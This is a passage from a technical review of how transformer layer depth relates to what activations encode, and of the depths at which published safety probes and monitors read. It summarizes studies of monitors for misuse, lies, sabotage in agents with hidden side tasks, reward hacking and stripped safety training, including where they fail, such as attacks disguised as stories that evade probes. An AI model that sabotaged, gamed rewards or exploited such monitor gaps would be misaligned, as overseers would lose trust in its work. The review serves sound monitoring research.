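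The details suggest that the J-lens distorted the early layers of GPT-2. Both lenses gain from favouring common tokens. After the experimenter removed most of that advantage, the logit lens ranked the right token about 900th out of roughly 50,000 at the first layer, while the J-lens ranked it about 41,000th. A random ordering would rank it about 25,000th on average. Leaving the first 32 positions of each text out of the average improved the J-lens's early-layer ranks about twentyfold, so unusual vectors at the start of a text had probably skewed its matrix. In GPT-2, at least, the J-lens failed in early layers where another method could read something. Gurnee and colleagues raise the same possibility for Claude. The test tells us nothing about the blending experiment.

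### Compression around the middle

Other researchers look for stages in the geometry of the vectors, without asking what the vectors represent. Fernando and Guitchounts used the condition number of each layer's Jacobian, which is its largest gain divided by its smallest:

κ = σ_max / σ_min

A layer with a high κ stretches some directions far more than others. In Llama 3.1 8B, κ was around a million in layers 0 to 4, between a hundred and a few thousand in layers 5 to 19, and between 100,000 and a million in layers 20 to 31. This gives three regions, with boundaries at 15.6% and 62.5% of depth.

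Two other measurements from the same study show no such regions. The overlap between a layer's strongest input directions and its strongest output directions rose steadily, from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. The groups of stream coordinates that tend to vary together also changed gradually with depth, with no discrete boundary. The researchers also examined OLMo 3 7B before any training and concluded that the three regions are largely a product of the architecture. An untrained network has not learned anything about words or meanings, so regions of this kind are poor evidence for a division of labour between layers.

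Rizwan and colleagues measured a different kind of compression, among the token vectors of a single prompt. They calculated the entropy of these vectors at each layer, which is low when the vectors lie mostly along a few directions. Entropy fell towards the middle of the network, then rose towards the output. The low point and the start of the recovery were at 40–60% of depth, where token identity is also hardest to read.

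Researchers disagree about what this compression does. According to Rizwan and colleagues, Skean et al. (2025) argue that compression discards detail and keeps what matters, so the compressed layers have the strongest representations. Rizwan and colleagues found the opposite in their models, where semantic scores dipped at mid-depth, in the compressed layers, and performance recovered only once entropy had begun to rise. Both groups advise against simply using the final layer.

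The results from Rizwan and colleagues count against a general rule that compression marks the best layers. They don't show that these layers are the worst either, since clustering and reranking showed no dip in the middle. Which layers are best seems to depend on what one tries to read. In Claude, the same range of depth lies within the workspace band, where the J-lens finds clear intermediate results. The two findings come from different models, but both could hold in one. A comparison of averaged text vectors depends on everything in them, whereas the lens picks out a few directions that account for at most a tenth of the variation. A probe that learns which directions to use could therefore do well in layers where a similarity search does badly.

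### How well the boundaries agree

| Source | What it measures | Boundaries or turning points |
|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | robustness, predictions, neuron types | after the first layers, about 50%, about 90% |
| Gurnee and colleagues | J-lens content, response to blends | about 38%, about 92% |
| Fernando and Guitchounts | how unevenly each layer stretches its input | 15.6%, 62.5% |
| Rizwan and colleagues | entropy of a prompt's token vectors | low point at 40–60% |

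The sources agree most near the top. Two of the four, using different methods on different models, report a change at around 90% of depth, where the vectors turn towards the next token. Lower down, there is no common boundary. Lad and colleagues' first stage ends well before the 38% boundary in Claude, and the J-lens measurements change only slowly at half depth, where Lad and colleagues place a transition.

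All these figures also average over tokens, which may hide large differences between them. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, argue that the depth that matters for a prediction varies with the token, and that methods which read one fixed layer for every token ignore this variation. Completing a grammatical pattern might depend mostly on early layers, for instance, and recalling a fact on middle ones. For each token in Llama 3.2 1B, they score a layer by how much the next token's log-probability would fall, to a first approximation, if the vector there were zero:

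score(l) = h(l) · ∂ log p(next token) / ∂h(l)

They then take the vector from the highest-scoring layer and train a sparse autoencoder on the selected vectors. This autoencoder finds 5,319 interpretable features, compared with 2,916 for one trained on a single layer three-quarters of the way through the model.

The comparison supports choosing a layer separately for each token, but it is weaker evidence about which layers compute the information. The vector at any layer contains everything that the layers below have added, so a high score doesn't mean that the layer itself did the computation. The choice of layer also depends heavily on the criterion. An earlier method that chose the layer whose vectors were easiest to reconstruct picked the same layer 99.4% of the time. Zeng and colleagues considered only layers between a quarter and three-quarters of the way up, partly because Lad and colleagues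 had assigned the earliest layers to detokenization, so their results can't show whether that stage exists.

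## What does fifteen percent of depth correspond to?

The proposed boundaries between stages fall at different depths, and only one of them, at 15.6% in Llama 3.1 8B, is close to fifteen percent. Comparing that percentage with the measurements in earlier sections means turning it into a number of layers. In a model with L layers, that is

layers completed = 0.15 × L

The result is seldom a whole number, so the depth someone actually reads depends on how they round it and how they count layers.

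| Layers in model | 15% exactly | Rounded to nearest | Rounded down | Nearest, but off by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.8 | 2 (16.7%) | 1 (8.3%) | 3 (25.0%) |
| 28 | 4.2 | 4 (14.3%) | 4 (14.3%) | 5 (17.9%) |
| 32 | 4.8 | 5 (15.6%) | 4 (12.5%) | 6 (18.8%) |
| 80 | 12.0 | 12 (15.0%) | 12 (15.0%) | 13 (16.3%) |

The last column covers a common indexing mistake. Someone who wants layer 5 may read the output of "layer 5" in software that numbers the first block 0, and so get the output after six layers. In a 12-layer model, "fifteen percent" can therefore mean anything from 8% to 25%. In an 80-layer model, the same choices move it by little more than one percentage point. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026), which studies models that answer from an intermediate layer, gives every depth as both a layer number and a fraction.

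### Reasons for reading near this depth

Busigin and Pinter come closest to giving a published reason for the 15% figure. They write that their six models with rotary position encoding reach the 80% mark for assembling words within roughly the first 15% of depth. This describes the general shape of some curves, and their own counts fit it only loosely. In those six models, two-piece words take 7% to 25% of depth and four-piece words take 19% to 44%.

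Google DeepMind hypothesised that the first 10–20% of layers specialise in nearby tokens, a range that also includes fifteen percent, but the team's test found a gradual decline. The 15.6% boundary in Llama 3.1 8B seems to come largely from the architecture, not from anything the model learned about words.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) intervenes a little higher up. It steers a 32-layer model by adding a vector to the activations at layers 6 to 10 (19% to 31% of depth) to change the model's behaviour. Its detector for the same concept, whether a situation is high-stakes, reads layer 20 (62.5%), which was selected by cross-validation. The best depth for changing a behaviour may therefore be a poor guide to the best depth for detecting it.

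None of these works argues that fifteen percent separates words from context, so the figure is a working choice. Such choices are common and can be tested. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) took the depths for its error detector from the literature, then retrained the detector with other depths. The detector scored 63.1 without the component that reads the chosen layers, 63.7 when that component read the lowest third of the network, and 75.6 when it read the middle third, so the lowest third added almost nothing on that task.

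### The measured ranges on one scale

The table lists the relative depth of each main result from earlier sections and marks it as an onset, a peak or a saturation point.

| What is measured | Model | Depth | Type of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of two-piece words | twelve models | 6–30% (7–34% counting completed layers) | saturation | Busigin and Pinter |
| Properties of a single object | Llama-3.2-3B | 7–25% | peak | Bogdan |
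| Relation between two items | Llama-3.3-70B | 15–20%, then 31–41% | two peaks | Bogdan |
| Relation between two items | Llama-3.2-3B | 29–43% | peak | Bogdan |
| Adjective reversed by "not" | Gemma 3 1B | 8–15%, then 31% | onset, then peak | Leung |
| Word sense, at the word | Llama 2 | 19–34% | peak | Liu and colleagues |
| Readable J-lens content | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 38% | onset | Gurnee and colleagues |
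| Implausible last word | Phi-2 | 56%, then 69% | onset, then peak | Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou |

Word sense peaks across a wider range of layers than some summaries suggest. Marques and colleagues put the Llama 2 peak at layers 6 to 8, or 19% to 25% of depth, and attribute it to similarity scores corrected for what all the vectors have in common. But the layer 6 figure comes from the uncorrected scores, and the corrected scores peaked as high as layer 11.

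The table also depends on how the layers are numbered. Bogdan read the input to each layer, so the 7–25% range for single objects assumes that numbering starts at 0. If it starts at 1, the range is 4–21%.

The word-sense peak in Llama 2 and the 38% onset in Claude can't be treated as one process following another. Word-sense accuracy in Llama 2 was already rising before its peak, so the peak doesn't show that word sense is missing at 15%. The onset in Claude concerns only content that one particular lens can read, so it doesn't show that contextual meaning starts there.

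In Llama-2-7B, fifteen percent of depth is about five layers. By then the model has assembled two-piece words, which take three layers. A three-piece word takes four layers if only its middle piece distinguishes it from the comparison word, and six if its first piece does, because that information has to move further. At this depth, word-sense accuracy is one layer short of its earliest peak. A monitor here would read many finished words and some unfinished ones, from vectors that already contain a good deal of context.

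### Is relative depth the right unit?

Fifteen percent could mark the same event in every model only if that event scaled with the number of layers. Word assembly often doesn't. Whatever their depth, the three Pythia models need four layers for two-piece words and seven for four-piece words. If a model with 80 layers needed the same numbers, the shares would shrink:

| | 32 layers | 80 layers |
|---|---|---|
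| Reading at 15% | 5 layers | 12 layers |
| Two-piece words, fixed count | 4 layers (12.5%) | 4 layers (5.0%) |
| Four-piece words, fixed count | 7 layers (21.9%) | 7 layers (8.8%) |
| Two-piece words, fixed share | 4 layers (12.5%) | 10 layers (12.5%) |

If assembling a word takes the same number of layers in both models, a monitor at 15% depth would read four-piece words two layers before they are assembled in the smaller model and five layers after in the larger one. The 80-layer column is an extrapolation, since the deepest model Busigin and Pinter tested has 48 layers.

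There is also evidence for relative depth. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, trained a linear map f from each layer m of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, to each layer l of Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48. They measured how far the mapped vectors missed:

error(m, l) = ‖h_14B(l) − f(h_1.5B(m))‖ / ‖h_14B(l)‖

Layers at the same relative depth matched best, and Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. But this result comes from one pair of models in one family. It also gives little evidence about whether to measure depth near the bottom as a fixed number of layers or a fixed share of them, because fifteen percent is layer 4 in one model and layer 7 in the other, a difference of only three layers.

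Comparing models with 32 and 80 layers separates the two ideas better. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, ran 2,048 web texts through 24 models. At each layer, they found the ten texts whose vectors were most similar to each text's, then counted how many of those ten were the same at two different layers. Layers generally matched best at similar relative depths. However, the early layers of Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B matched almost one to one, and Wolfram and Schein say this usually holds for the first 15 to 20 layers. By that pattern, layer 12 of the 80-layer model, at 15% depth, corresponds to layer 12 of the 32-layer model, at 37.5%, whereas proportional scaling would predict layer 5.

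Their significance test can't decide between these patterns. It asks whether layer pairs near the diagonal of the comparison are more alike than the rest, and for these two models it counts a pair as near the diagonal if

j ≤ i ≤ j + 48

where i is the layer in the larger model and j the layer in the smaller. Both one-to-one and proportional matches satisfy this. Wolfram and Schein suggest that every model has to parse its input, whatever its size, while larger models spend their extra layers on more abstract work in the middle. That would explain why the first few layers behave differently from the network as a whole, but they didn't test it.

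Bogdan's results for relations between two items are consistent with measuring depth by either layer number or relative depth. The 80-layer model has two peaks. The first is closer in layer number to the 28-layer model's single peak, while the second is at about the same relative depth as that peak. Which unit fits better depends on which of the two peaks corresponds to the one in the smaller model.

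In *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Xu (2025) combined changes between neighbouring layers in geometry, probe scores and attention patterns, and took the two largest peaks as boundaries. The lower boundary was at 31% to 41% of depth in four Llama models with 32 to 80 layers, which seems to support relative depth well, but it ranged from 5% to 25% in four Qwen models.

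These locations are very uncertain. When Zhang and colleagues resampled their data 1,000 times, the 95% interval for the lower boundary was at least 19 layers wide in seven of the eight models, and 59 layers wide in the 80-layer model. They attribute the wide intervals to gradual transitions, which may be right, but a boundary that could lie almost anywhere in the network can't support a rule about where monitors should read.

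Properties that peak in later layers sometimes do so at a similar share of depth across model sizes. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tested a probe for true and false statements in seven sizes of Qwen2.5. The best layer ranged from 16 to 64, but it was always at 64% to 80% of depth. Other properties follow neither rule. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) probed for whether a prompt looks like a test or real use. In Gemma 2, the peak was at 98% of depth in the 9B model (roughly layer 41 of 42) and 30% in the 27B model (roughly layer 14 of 46).

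### Why models differ

Position encoding has the clearest effect on the early layers. Busigin and Pinter copied the whole vector at a word's last piece from a successful run to a failed one after two layers. This closed 52% to 83% of the gap in models with rotary encoding, but only 2% to 26% in those with learned absolute positions. The two groups overlapped in model width, number of layers, tokenizer and training data. At fifteen percent of depth, OPT 6.7B, which uses learned positions, has completed five of the eleven layers it needs for a two-piece word. Llama-2-7B has the same number of layers and finished two layers earlier.

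The effect of scale depends on the property. Scale does not change the number of layers the Pythia models need for word assembly and hardly changes the relative depth of the truth probe, but it moves the peak for evaluation awareness by most of the network's depth. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that the best depth for a hallucination probe ranged from 9% in GPT-2 Small to 85% in Qwen2.5-7B. In Pythia-410M, the best layer was the embedding itself, but the paper flags this as a possible error in extracting the activations.

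The training objective matters as well. Liu and colleagues use it to explain why word sense is clearest near the top of BERT Large but in roughly the lowest third of Llama 2. According to Marques and colleagues, Skean et al. (2025) also found that the objective determines whether the best representations are concentrated in the middle layers or spread across the network.

Training a model to follow instructions probably changes the early layers less than the later ones. Wolfram and Schein compared Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version and found that the two matched at every depth on web text but diverged in the later layers on prompts that contained instructions. An early transition measured in a base model may therefore also appear in its chat version, although their method compares whole texts and could miss a change at a single word.

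### Measuring the transition in a new model

With this much variation, finding where context becomes readable in a particular model requires measurement, starting with matched contexts. For word sense, these can be pairs like the two sentences about the bank, with new clue words in the test set.

To test for wider context, researchers can vary the text before an identical passage. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude either to predict the next word or to name its part of speech, and followed both questions with the same passage. Labels such as "adjective" appeared in the J-lens within the passage only after the question about part of speech. Since the passage was identical, the question must have caused the difference.

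The next step is a layer sweep, which trains a separate probe on the embedding and on the output of every layer. Sampling only some layers can be too coarse for early transitions. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probes twelve evenly spaced layers in each model, from the embedding to the last. This gives models of different depths an equal number of chances to produce a high score, but the samples are nine percentage points of depth apart, and fifteen percent falls between the second and the third. Probing every layer in the lowest third of the network is better, even if the sampling is sparser above that.

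A probe on the embedding, at layer 0, provides the baseline. If it beats chance on matched pairs, it can predict the answer from the vocabulary, the tokenization or the word's position. *How Much is Left?* (2026) used this check on probes that predict how many tokens remain in a model's answer. The layer 0 probe did far worse than one that read all the layers, so the current token alone couldn't explain the all-layer probe's performance.

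The definition of the transition should be fixed before anyone looks at the curve, because published criteria give different answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) selects the earliest layer l that satisfies

AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (AUROC_max − 0.5)

The "Earliest Informative Layer", despite its name, is closer to saturation than to onset. *Inside the Loop* (2026) defines onset as the first depth at which a probe beats one trained on shuffled labels by at least 0.5. This works when there are many possible answers, because guessing scores almost nothing. With two answers, guessing scores about 0.5, so the probe would have to be perfect. On Leung's negation curve, using accuracy in place of AUROC, the Earliest Informative Layer is layer 7 of 26 (27%) and onset as defined by *Inside the Loop* is layer 8 (31%), although the signal was above chance from layer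 4 (15%).

Onset is better defined as the first layer at which the 95% confidence interval for the gain in accuracy over the embedding lies wholly above zero and stays there in the next layer. Requiring two consecutive layers guards against brief dips and spikes like the one in Leung's curve. To get the interval, the experimenter resamples the data many times, retraining the probes and recomputing the gain each time. The resampling should draw whole groups of sentences that share a clue, because such sentences aren't independent. Finding the onset in every resample also gives an interval for its depth.

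Sample size limits what this can show. For n independent test cases and an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

The margin of error is about 12 percentage points with 64 test cases, 5 with 400 and 2 with 2,500. A small test set therefore tends to make the onset appear later than it is, because a weak early signal is hard to distinguish from chance. Neighbouring layers aren't independent evidence, because each adds only a little to the same residual stream. When Wolfram and Schein treated all their layer comparisons as independent, their largest p-value was 0.0000008. Allowing for the similarity of nearby layers raised it to about 0.005.

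Choosing the peak layer and reporting its score on the same data overstates the result. *Character Information in Language Models* avoids this by choosing the layer on two parts of the data and scoring it on a third, and finds that the overstatement averages 0.001 to 0.019 in accuracy, depending on the task. The location of a peak can be much less certain than its height. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), AUROC for each concept and model varied by at most 0.04 between layers from three-eighths of depth upwards, so there is little reason to call any one of them the best.

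The last check is to repeat the analysis with the activations scaled differently. Bouwens, in *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, probed four models for 16 categories of task and compared the order in which the categories became readable. Rank agreement with the standard analysis was only 0.287 with unscaled activations and 0.101 with every vector scaled to the same length. Bouwens therefore reports only early, middle and late bins. If an onset in a 32-layer model moves between layers 3 and 9 when the scaling changes, the analysis can place it only between 9% and 28% of depth, a range too wide to single out fifteen percent.

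## At which depths have monitors been read, and how well did they work?

Published monitors mostly read the middle and upper layers, between about 30% and 90% of depth. Several teams tried nothing lower, so we can learn little from this about early layers. Monitors also differ in what they look for, which tokens they read and how they combine them, and these choices can change the results a great deal even at the same layer.

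### Monitors for misuse, sabotage and tampering

Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash look for users who want help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, read the residual stream at one layer "from the middle of the model" and use every token of the prompt. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks inserted into very long prompts, since a few harmful tokens hardly move the average. The probe they selected scores each stretch of ten tokens separately and keeps the highest score:

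score = max over t of (Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j), where j runs over the ten tokens ending at t

Here v_j is the score of token j and α_j is a weight that depends on the token's activation. This probe read the same layer and missed 3% of the long attacks. Its error across all the tests was 2.64%, on a scale that gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. The error was 6.18% for the averaging probe and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when prompted to classify the requests. The selected probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories. When Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain, the combination had a lower error than either alone, though with wide error bars.

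Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, compared four ranges of layers in Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers. Their detector looks for 23 elements of behaviour, such as making a threat or discussing taxes, at each token the model generates. Simple rules then combine the elements, so that a threat plus taxes counts as a tax scam. Layers 13 to 26 worked best, which is about 41% to 84% of depth, depending on how the layers are numbered. The average AUROC over nine kinds of misuse was 0.99. However, GPT-4.1 wrote both the training data and the misuse conversations, and the detector raised false alarms on 8.8% of conversations from UltraChat, a general chat dataset. The team also compared the layer ranges on the same nine kinds of misuse, so the reported results may be slightly too high.

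In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) read six layers, at 30%, 42%, 55%, 67%, 80% and 90% of depth, to detect lies and sabotage. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts labelled by whether the assistant says something it should know to be false. To check an agent, they added a question after each action, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in the answer "No", then "Yes", and took the difference between the probe's two scores. The question makes the model more likely to gather the relevant information at a known position, which may make the exact layer less important.

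The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, a test in which some agents have a hidden side task, and 0.980 on a similar test called BashArena. The best monitors that read only the text of the agent's actions scored 0.977 and 0.976. This comparison isn't quite even, because the agent's activations can reflect its system prompt, which the text monitors didn't see.

The interpretability company Goodfire built probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing the task. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire found an internal signal of cheating by taking the difference between average activations on simple synthetic code examples. The probes caught cases that language models missed when reading the agent's written reasoning. Goodfire's summary of its findings doesn't specify a layer, so the result doesn't support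 reading at any particular depth.

Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, scans a model before deployment to see whether someone has removed its safety training. The scan runs 16 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, reads the last token, and picks the layer between 40% and 80% of depth with the largest separation:

separation = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / σ_pooled

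The μ's are the average positions of the two groups along the line between their centres, and σ_pooled is their typical spread. A low separation suggests that the safety training is missing. With thresholds set on the other models, the scan classified 10 of 14 models correctly. Its most serious miss was a modified Llama 3.1 model that complied with 97% of harmful requests but had a separation of 5.45, well inside the normal range. Messenger attributes this to fine-tuning that changed the model's behaviour without changing how it represents harmful requests. The scan computes both the direction and the separation from the same 16 pairs, which inflates the scores.

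A fifth target is faulty reasoning. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes probes for two models with 36 layers each.

| Source | Target | Model | Depth | Tokens read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | requests for cyberattacks | Gemini 2.5 Flash | one middle layer | whole prompt | weighted error 2.64% |
| Rozenfeld and colleagues | nine kinds of misuse | Mistral-7B | about 41–84% | each generated token | average AUROC 0.99 |
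| Hollinsworth and colleagues | lies and sabotage | nine open-weight models | six layers, 30–90% | added question and answer | AUROC up to 0.987 |
| Messenger | removed safety training | 14 models, 1B to 9B | best layer in 40–80% | last token of prompt | 10 of 14 correct |
| *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* | reasoning failures | Qwen3-4B and 8B | about 64–67% | at or before the end of each step | AUROC about 0.73 and 0.71 |

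The results in the last column come from different tasks and measures, so comparing them doesn't show which depth works best. Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion probes, about two-thirds of the way through the model, fall in the same broad region.

### The best layer moves, and its neighbours are often as good

Hallucination probes are the clearest evidence against a single best depth. *Detection Without Correction* asked seven models 500 trivia questions and tried to predict, before each answer began, whether it would be wrong. The table gives the depths and accuracy of these probes.

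| Model | Best depth | Probe AUROC before the answer | AUROC from output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0% (possible error) | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small | 9% | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 25% | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Pythia-160M | 45% | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 47% | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPT-2 XL | 59% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% | 0.63 | 0.75 |

Output confidence, the probability the model gave to its own answer, beat the probe in every model here. The main argument for still using a probe is that output confidence isn't available until the model has answered.

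These signals are so weak that the best depths are hard to trust. With 500 questions, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.63 is about 0.03 for Qwen2.5-7B and closer to 0.04 for GPT-2 Small, which answered few questions correctly. Comparisons between layers are somewhat more precise because they use the same questions, but noise could easily hide a small real difference. Pythia-160M showed no signal at this position, so its "best" depth of 45% is meaningless. The range from 9% to 85% is a reason not to copy a layer from one model to another, but it probably exaggerates how much the true best depth varies.

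Stronger probes often perform about equally well across a broad range of layers instead of peaking sharply at one. For reasoning failures, AUROC was highest at layer 23 in both Qwen3 models, but its confidence interval overlapped those of most neighbouring layers. *TRACE* (2026) describes a monitor for harmful responses that reads one layer in each of three models (20, 14 and 34). When the team repeated the search in two of these models with longer texts and new random seeds, the chosen layers were within 0.25 percentage points of the best accuracy. Both studies also searched low layers, but the chosen layers were well above 15% of depth.

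Test data can also make a layer search misleading. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, built probes for robot instructions that give an ordinary task a harmful purpose, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. They excluded the lowest quarter of the layers from their search because those layers mainly encode token identity and do no better than a classifier that only counts words. But the word-counting classifier already scored 0.97 to 1.00 on their data, so almost any layer could look excellent, and the search couldn't show which layers represent the purpose. Excluding the early layers was therefore a judgement based on other knowledge.

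Some teams also break ties in favour of lower layers. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* takes the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC, which was still at 62.5% of depth. *TRACE* has a similar rule.

### One layer, an average, or a probe across layers

A team that doesn't want to bet on one layer can read several. To average layers, one trains a separate linear probe on each of k layers, uses the logistic function σ to turn each probe's score s_l into a number between 0 and 1, and takes the mean:

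average score = (1/k) Σ σ(s_l)

Every layer has equal weight, so layers without a signal dilute the result. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore drop any layer whose probe has a training loss above 0.6; guessing gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. All six of their layers passed.

The alternative is to join the vectors end to end and learn all the weights together, with w_l as the weights for layer l:

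s = Σ w_l · h(l) + b

A joint probe can put a positive weight on one layer and a negative weight on another. Because every layer adds to the residual stream, h(20) − h(5) is exactly what layers 6 to 20 contributed. The probe can use that difference to subtract some of what an early layer already held, such as the identity of the word. An early layer could therefore improve a monitor even if it is a poor place to read on its own. But the probe can also rely on early vocabulary information when that helps it fit the training data.

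The team behind *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* compared a probe on the last token at one layer with a joint probe that reads all layers at every token and keeps the highest smoothed score. For a 7B model with 28 layers and a stream 3,584 numbers wide, the first has 3,584 weights and the second has 28 × 3,584 = 100,352. The larger probe needs more labelled examples. With error defined as 1 − AUROC, N as the model's size in billions of parameters and D as the number of labels, its error at telling true from false statements in Qwen2.5 roughly follows

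E = E_floor + (0.5 − E_floor) × B / (B + D√N)

E_floor = 0.15 × N^(−0.22), with B = 3,400

For N = 7, the error floor is about 0.10. The formula gives an error of 0.32 with 1,000 labels and 0.10, almost at the floor, with 100,000. The one-layer probe gets close to its own floor with fewer labels, but the all-layer probe does better with many labels. So a team with a few hundred examples would probably do better with one layer.

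Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained a small transformer that attends across both tokens and layers, and a probe that uses the averages and covariances of the joined vectors. On Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, both reached an AUROC of 0.98 on SHADE-Arena, compared with 0.89 for averaged linear probes. On the other larger models, all the designs scored within 0.05 of each other.

These comparisons don't isolate the benefit of extra layers, because the multi-layer probes also read more tokens. Where only the layers changed, the gains were small. In the hallucination study, joining layers raised AUROC by 0.3% to 0.8%, and averaging them lowered it by 1.2% to 2.1%. For reasoning failures, reading layers 23 and 24 together was statistically indistinguishable from reading layer 23 alone. Much of the multi-layer probes' advantage may therefore come from the extra tokens, as it did for Gemini,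 where the layer never changed.

### Why a direction from one layer can fail at another

A probe trained at one layer can't be assumed to work at another, because a concept's direction can change between layers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* measures this change. It defines the direction at each layer as the difference between the average vectors of sentences with and without the concept. It then divides the layers into regions, each around a peak in how well the two groups separate, and compares the directions at the start and end of each region. Across 17 concepts, including deception, and 29 models, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.285. Two independent estimates at the same layer had a cosine of about 0.97 in most models tested, so estimation noise can't explain most of the change. However, that check used layers with a clear signal, and estimates at the start of a region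 are noisier.

The effect on a monitor follows from the geometry. Suppose the group averages at layer m are a distance D apart along u(m), and someone applies a probe with a weight vector w of length 1 from another layer. The gap between the average scores is

gap = D × cos(w, u(m))

With a cosine of 0.285, the gap shrinks by more than 70%, but the spread of the scores may not shrink at all. The published cosines are absolute values, so they don't show whether the direction reverses, which would make the monitor rank harmless text above harmful text. The old alarm threshold may also be wrong, since the average vector changes from layer to layer.

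Miscounting by one layer can weaken a monitor. The largest turn between neighbouring layers averaged 0.38 (a cosine of 0.62), so a monitor trained on one of those layers and read from the next would lose over a third of its gap. Training and reading at the same layer, with the same code to extract the activations, avoids this loss.

It is less clear that monitors should wait until a direction has stopped turning. In 69% of cases, removing the direction just after a region ended suppressed the concept in the final layer more than removing it at the region's peak. But compared with removal at other layers of similar depth, it did better in only 53% of cases, which is indistinguishable from chance. The advantage apparently came from being later in the network rather than from the direction having settled. Even the benefit of depth may not apply to monitors, because late removal leaves the model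 fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept, and monitors don't remove anything. The method also always ends a concept's last region at the final layer, which accounts for part of the late settling.

### Residual stream, attention output or MLP output

Most monitors read the residual stream after a block has added to it, but they can also read the output of the attention part or the MLP before it is added. Cappelli argues in a post submitted to the forum LessWrong that MLP outputs are two to six times better than the residual stream. In Phi-3 Mini, the separation between harmful and harmless prompts was 0.392 at the MLP output of layer 16 and 0.063 in the residual stream. LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its policy on text written with language models.

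The measure behind these figures is 1 minus the cosine between the two class averages, and it doesn't show how well a probe would work. Write the harmful average as c + δ and the harmless one as c − δ, where c is what they share and δ, at right angles to c, is what distinguishes them. Then

1 − cos = 2‖δ‖² / (‖c‖² + ‖δ‖²)

If δ has length 1, increasing the length of c from 2 to 5.5 lowers this measure from 0.40 to 0.064, which is almost exactly the reported drop. A linear probe would barely notice, because the shared part cancels when it compares the classes:

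w · (c + δ) − w · (c − δ) = 2 w · δ

The probe's constant term b absorbs w · c. The rest of the residual stream could still make the probe less accurate by adding variation along δ, but showing that would require testing a probe on prompts it wasn't trained on, and Cappelli reports no such test. The script in the post uses eight prompts of each kind and extracts only the residual stream, so it can't reproduce the comparison with MLP outputs.

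Rozenfeld and colleagues trained classifiers at different sites and detected 95.5% of misuse from attention outputs, against 82.3% from the alternative. It is unclear what the alternative was. The main text describes it as MLP outputs, while an appendix gives results for "hidden states", a usual name for the residual stream. The nine detection rates in the appendix also average 82.3%, so the two passages seem to describe the same experiment. The appendix adds that the vectors from the alternative site were four times as wide, which fits the expanded layer inside an MLP better than the residual stream. If so, the experiment contradicts the claim that MLPs are the best place to read and leaves the residual stream untested. The extra width may also have made the classifier more prone to overfitting, with only 300 training samples per element of behaviour.

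Attention outputs plausibly suit a monitor because, as Li and Subramani found, they carry less of a word's identity than the residual stream does, so a classifier has less vocabulary to rely on.

### What reading early saves

An early monitor saves computation only if the model stops. If a monitor blocks a prompt at 15% of depth, the model skips the remaining 85% of the layers. If the monitor lets the prompt through, every layer has to run anyway. Across all traffic, the share of prompt computation saved is

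saving = p × (1 − r)

where p is the share of prompts blocked and r is the relative depth of the monitor. If it blocks one prompt in a hundred, reading at 15% saves 0.85% and reading at 60% saves 0.40%. The difference is less than half a percent of the layer computation.

Blocking a prompt also avoids the compute for writing the reply, and that saving doesn't depend on depth. Take a prompt and a reply of 1,000 tokens each, and assume every token takes the same compute. Blocking at 15% of depth avoids 92.5% of the total compute, blocking at 60% avoids 70%, and blocking after the full prompt has run still avoids 50%. For a monitor that reads generated tokens, using an early layer saves even less, because the model needs every layer to produce the next token and can stop partway only on the token that triggers the alarm.

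The compute used by the probe itself is little reason to avoid reading late layers or several layers. In a model with a stream 4,096 numbers wide, a linear probe does 4,096 multiplications per token, while a standard transformer layer does about 200 million (12 × 4,096²). Rozenfeld and colleagues measured an extra 0.21 milliseconds per token on top of 31.8, although their detector is a recurrent network that reads many layers. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job.

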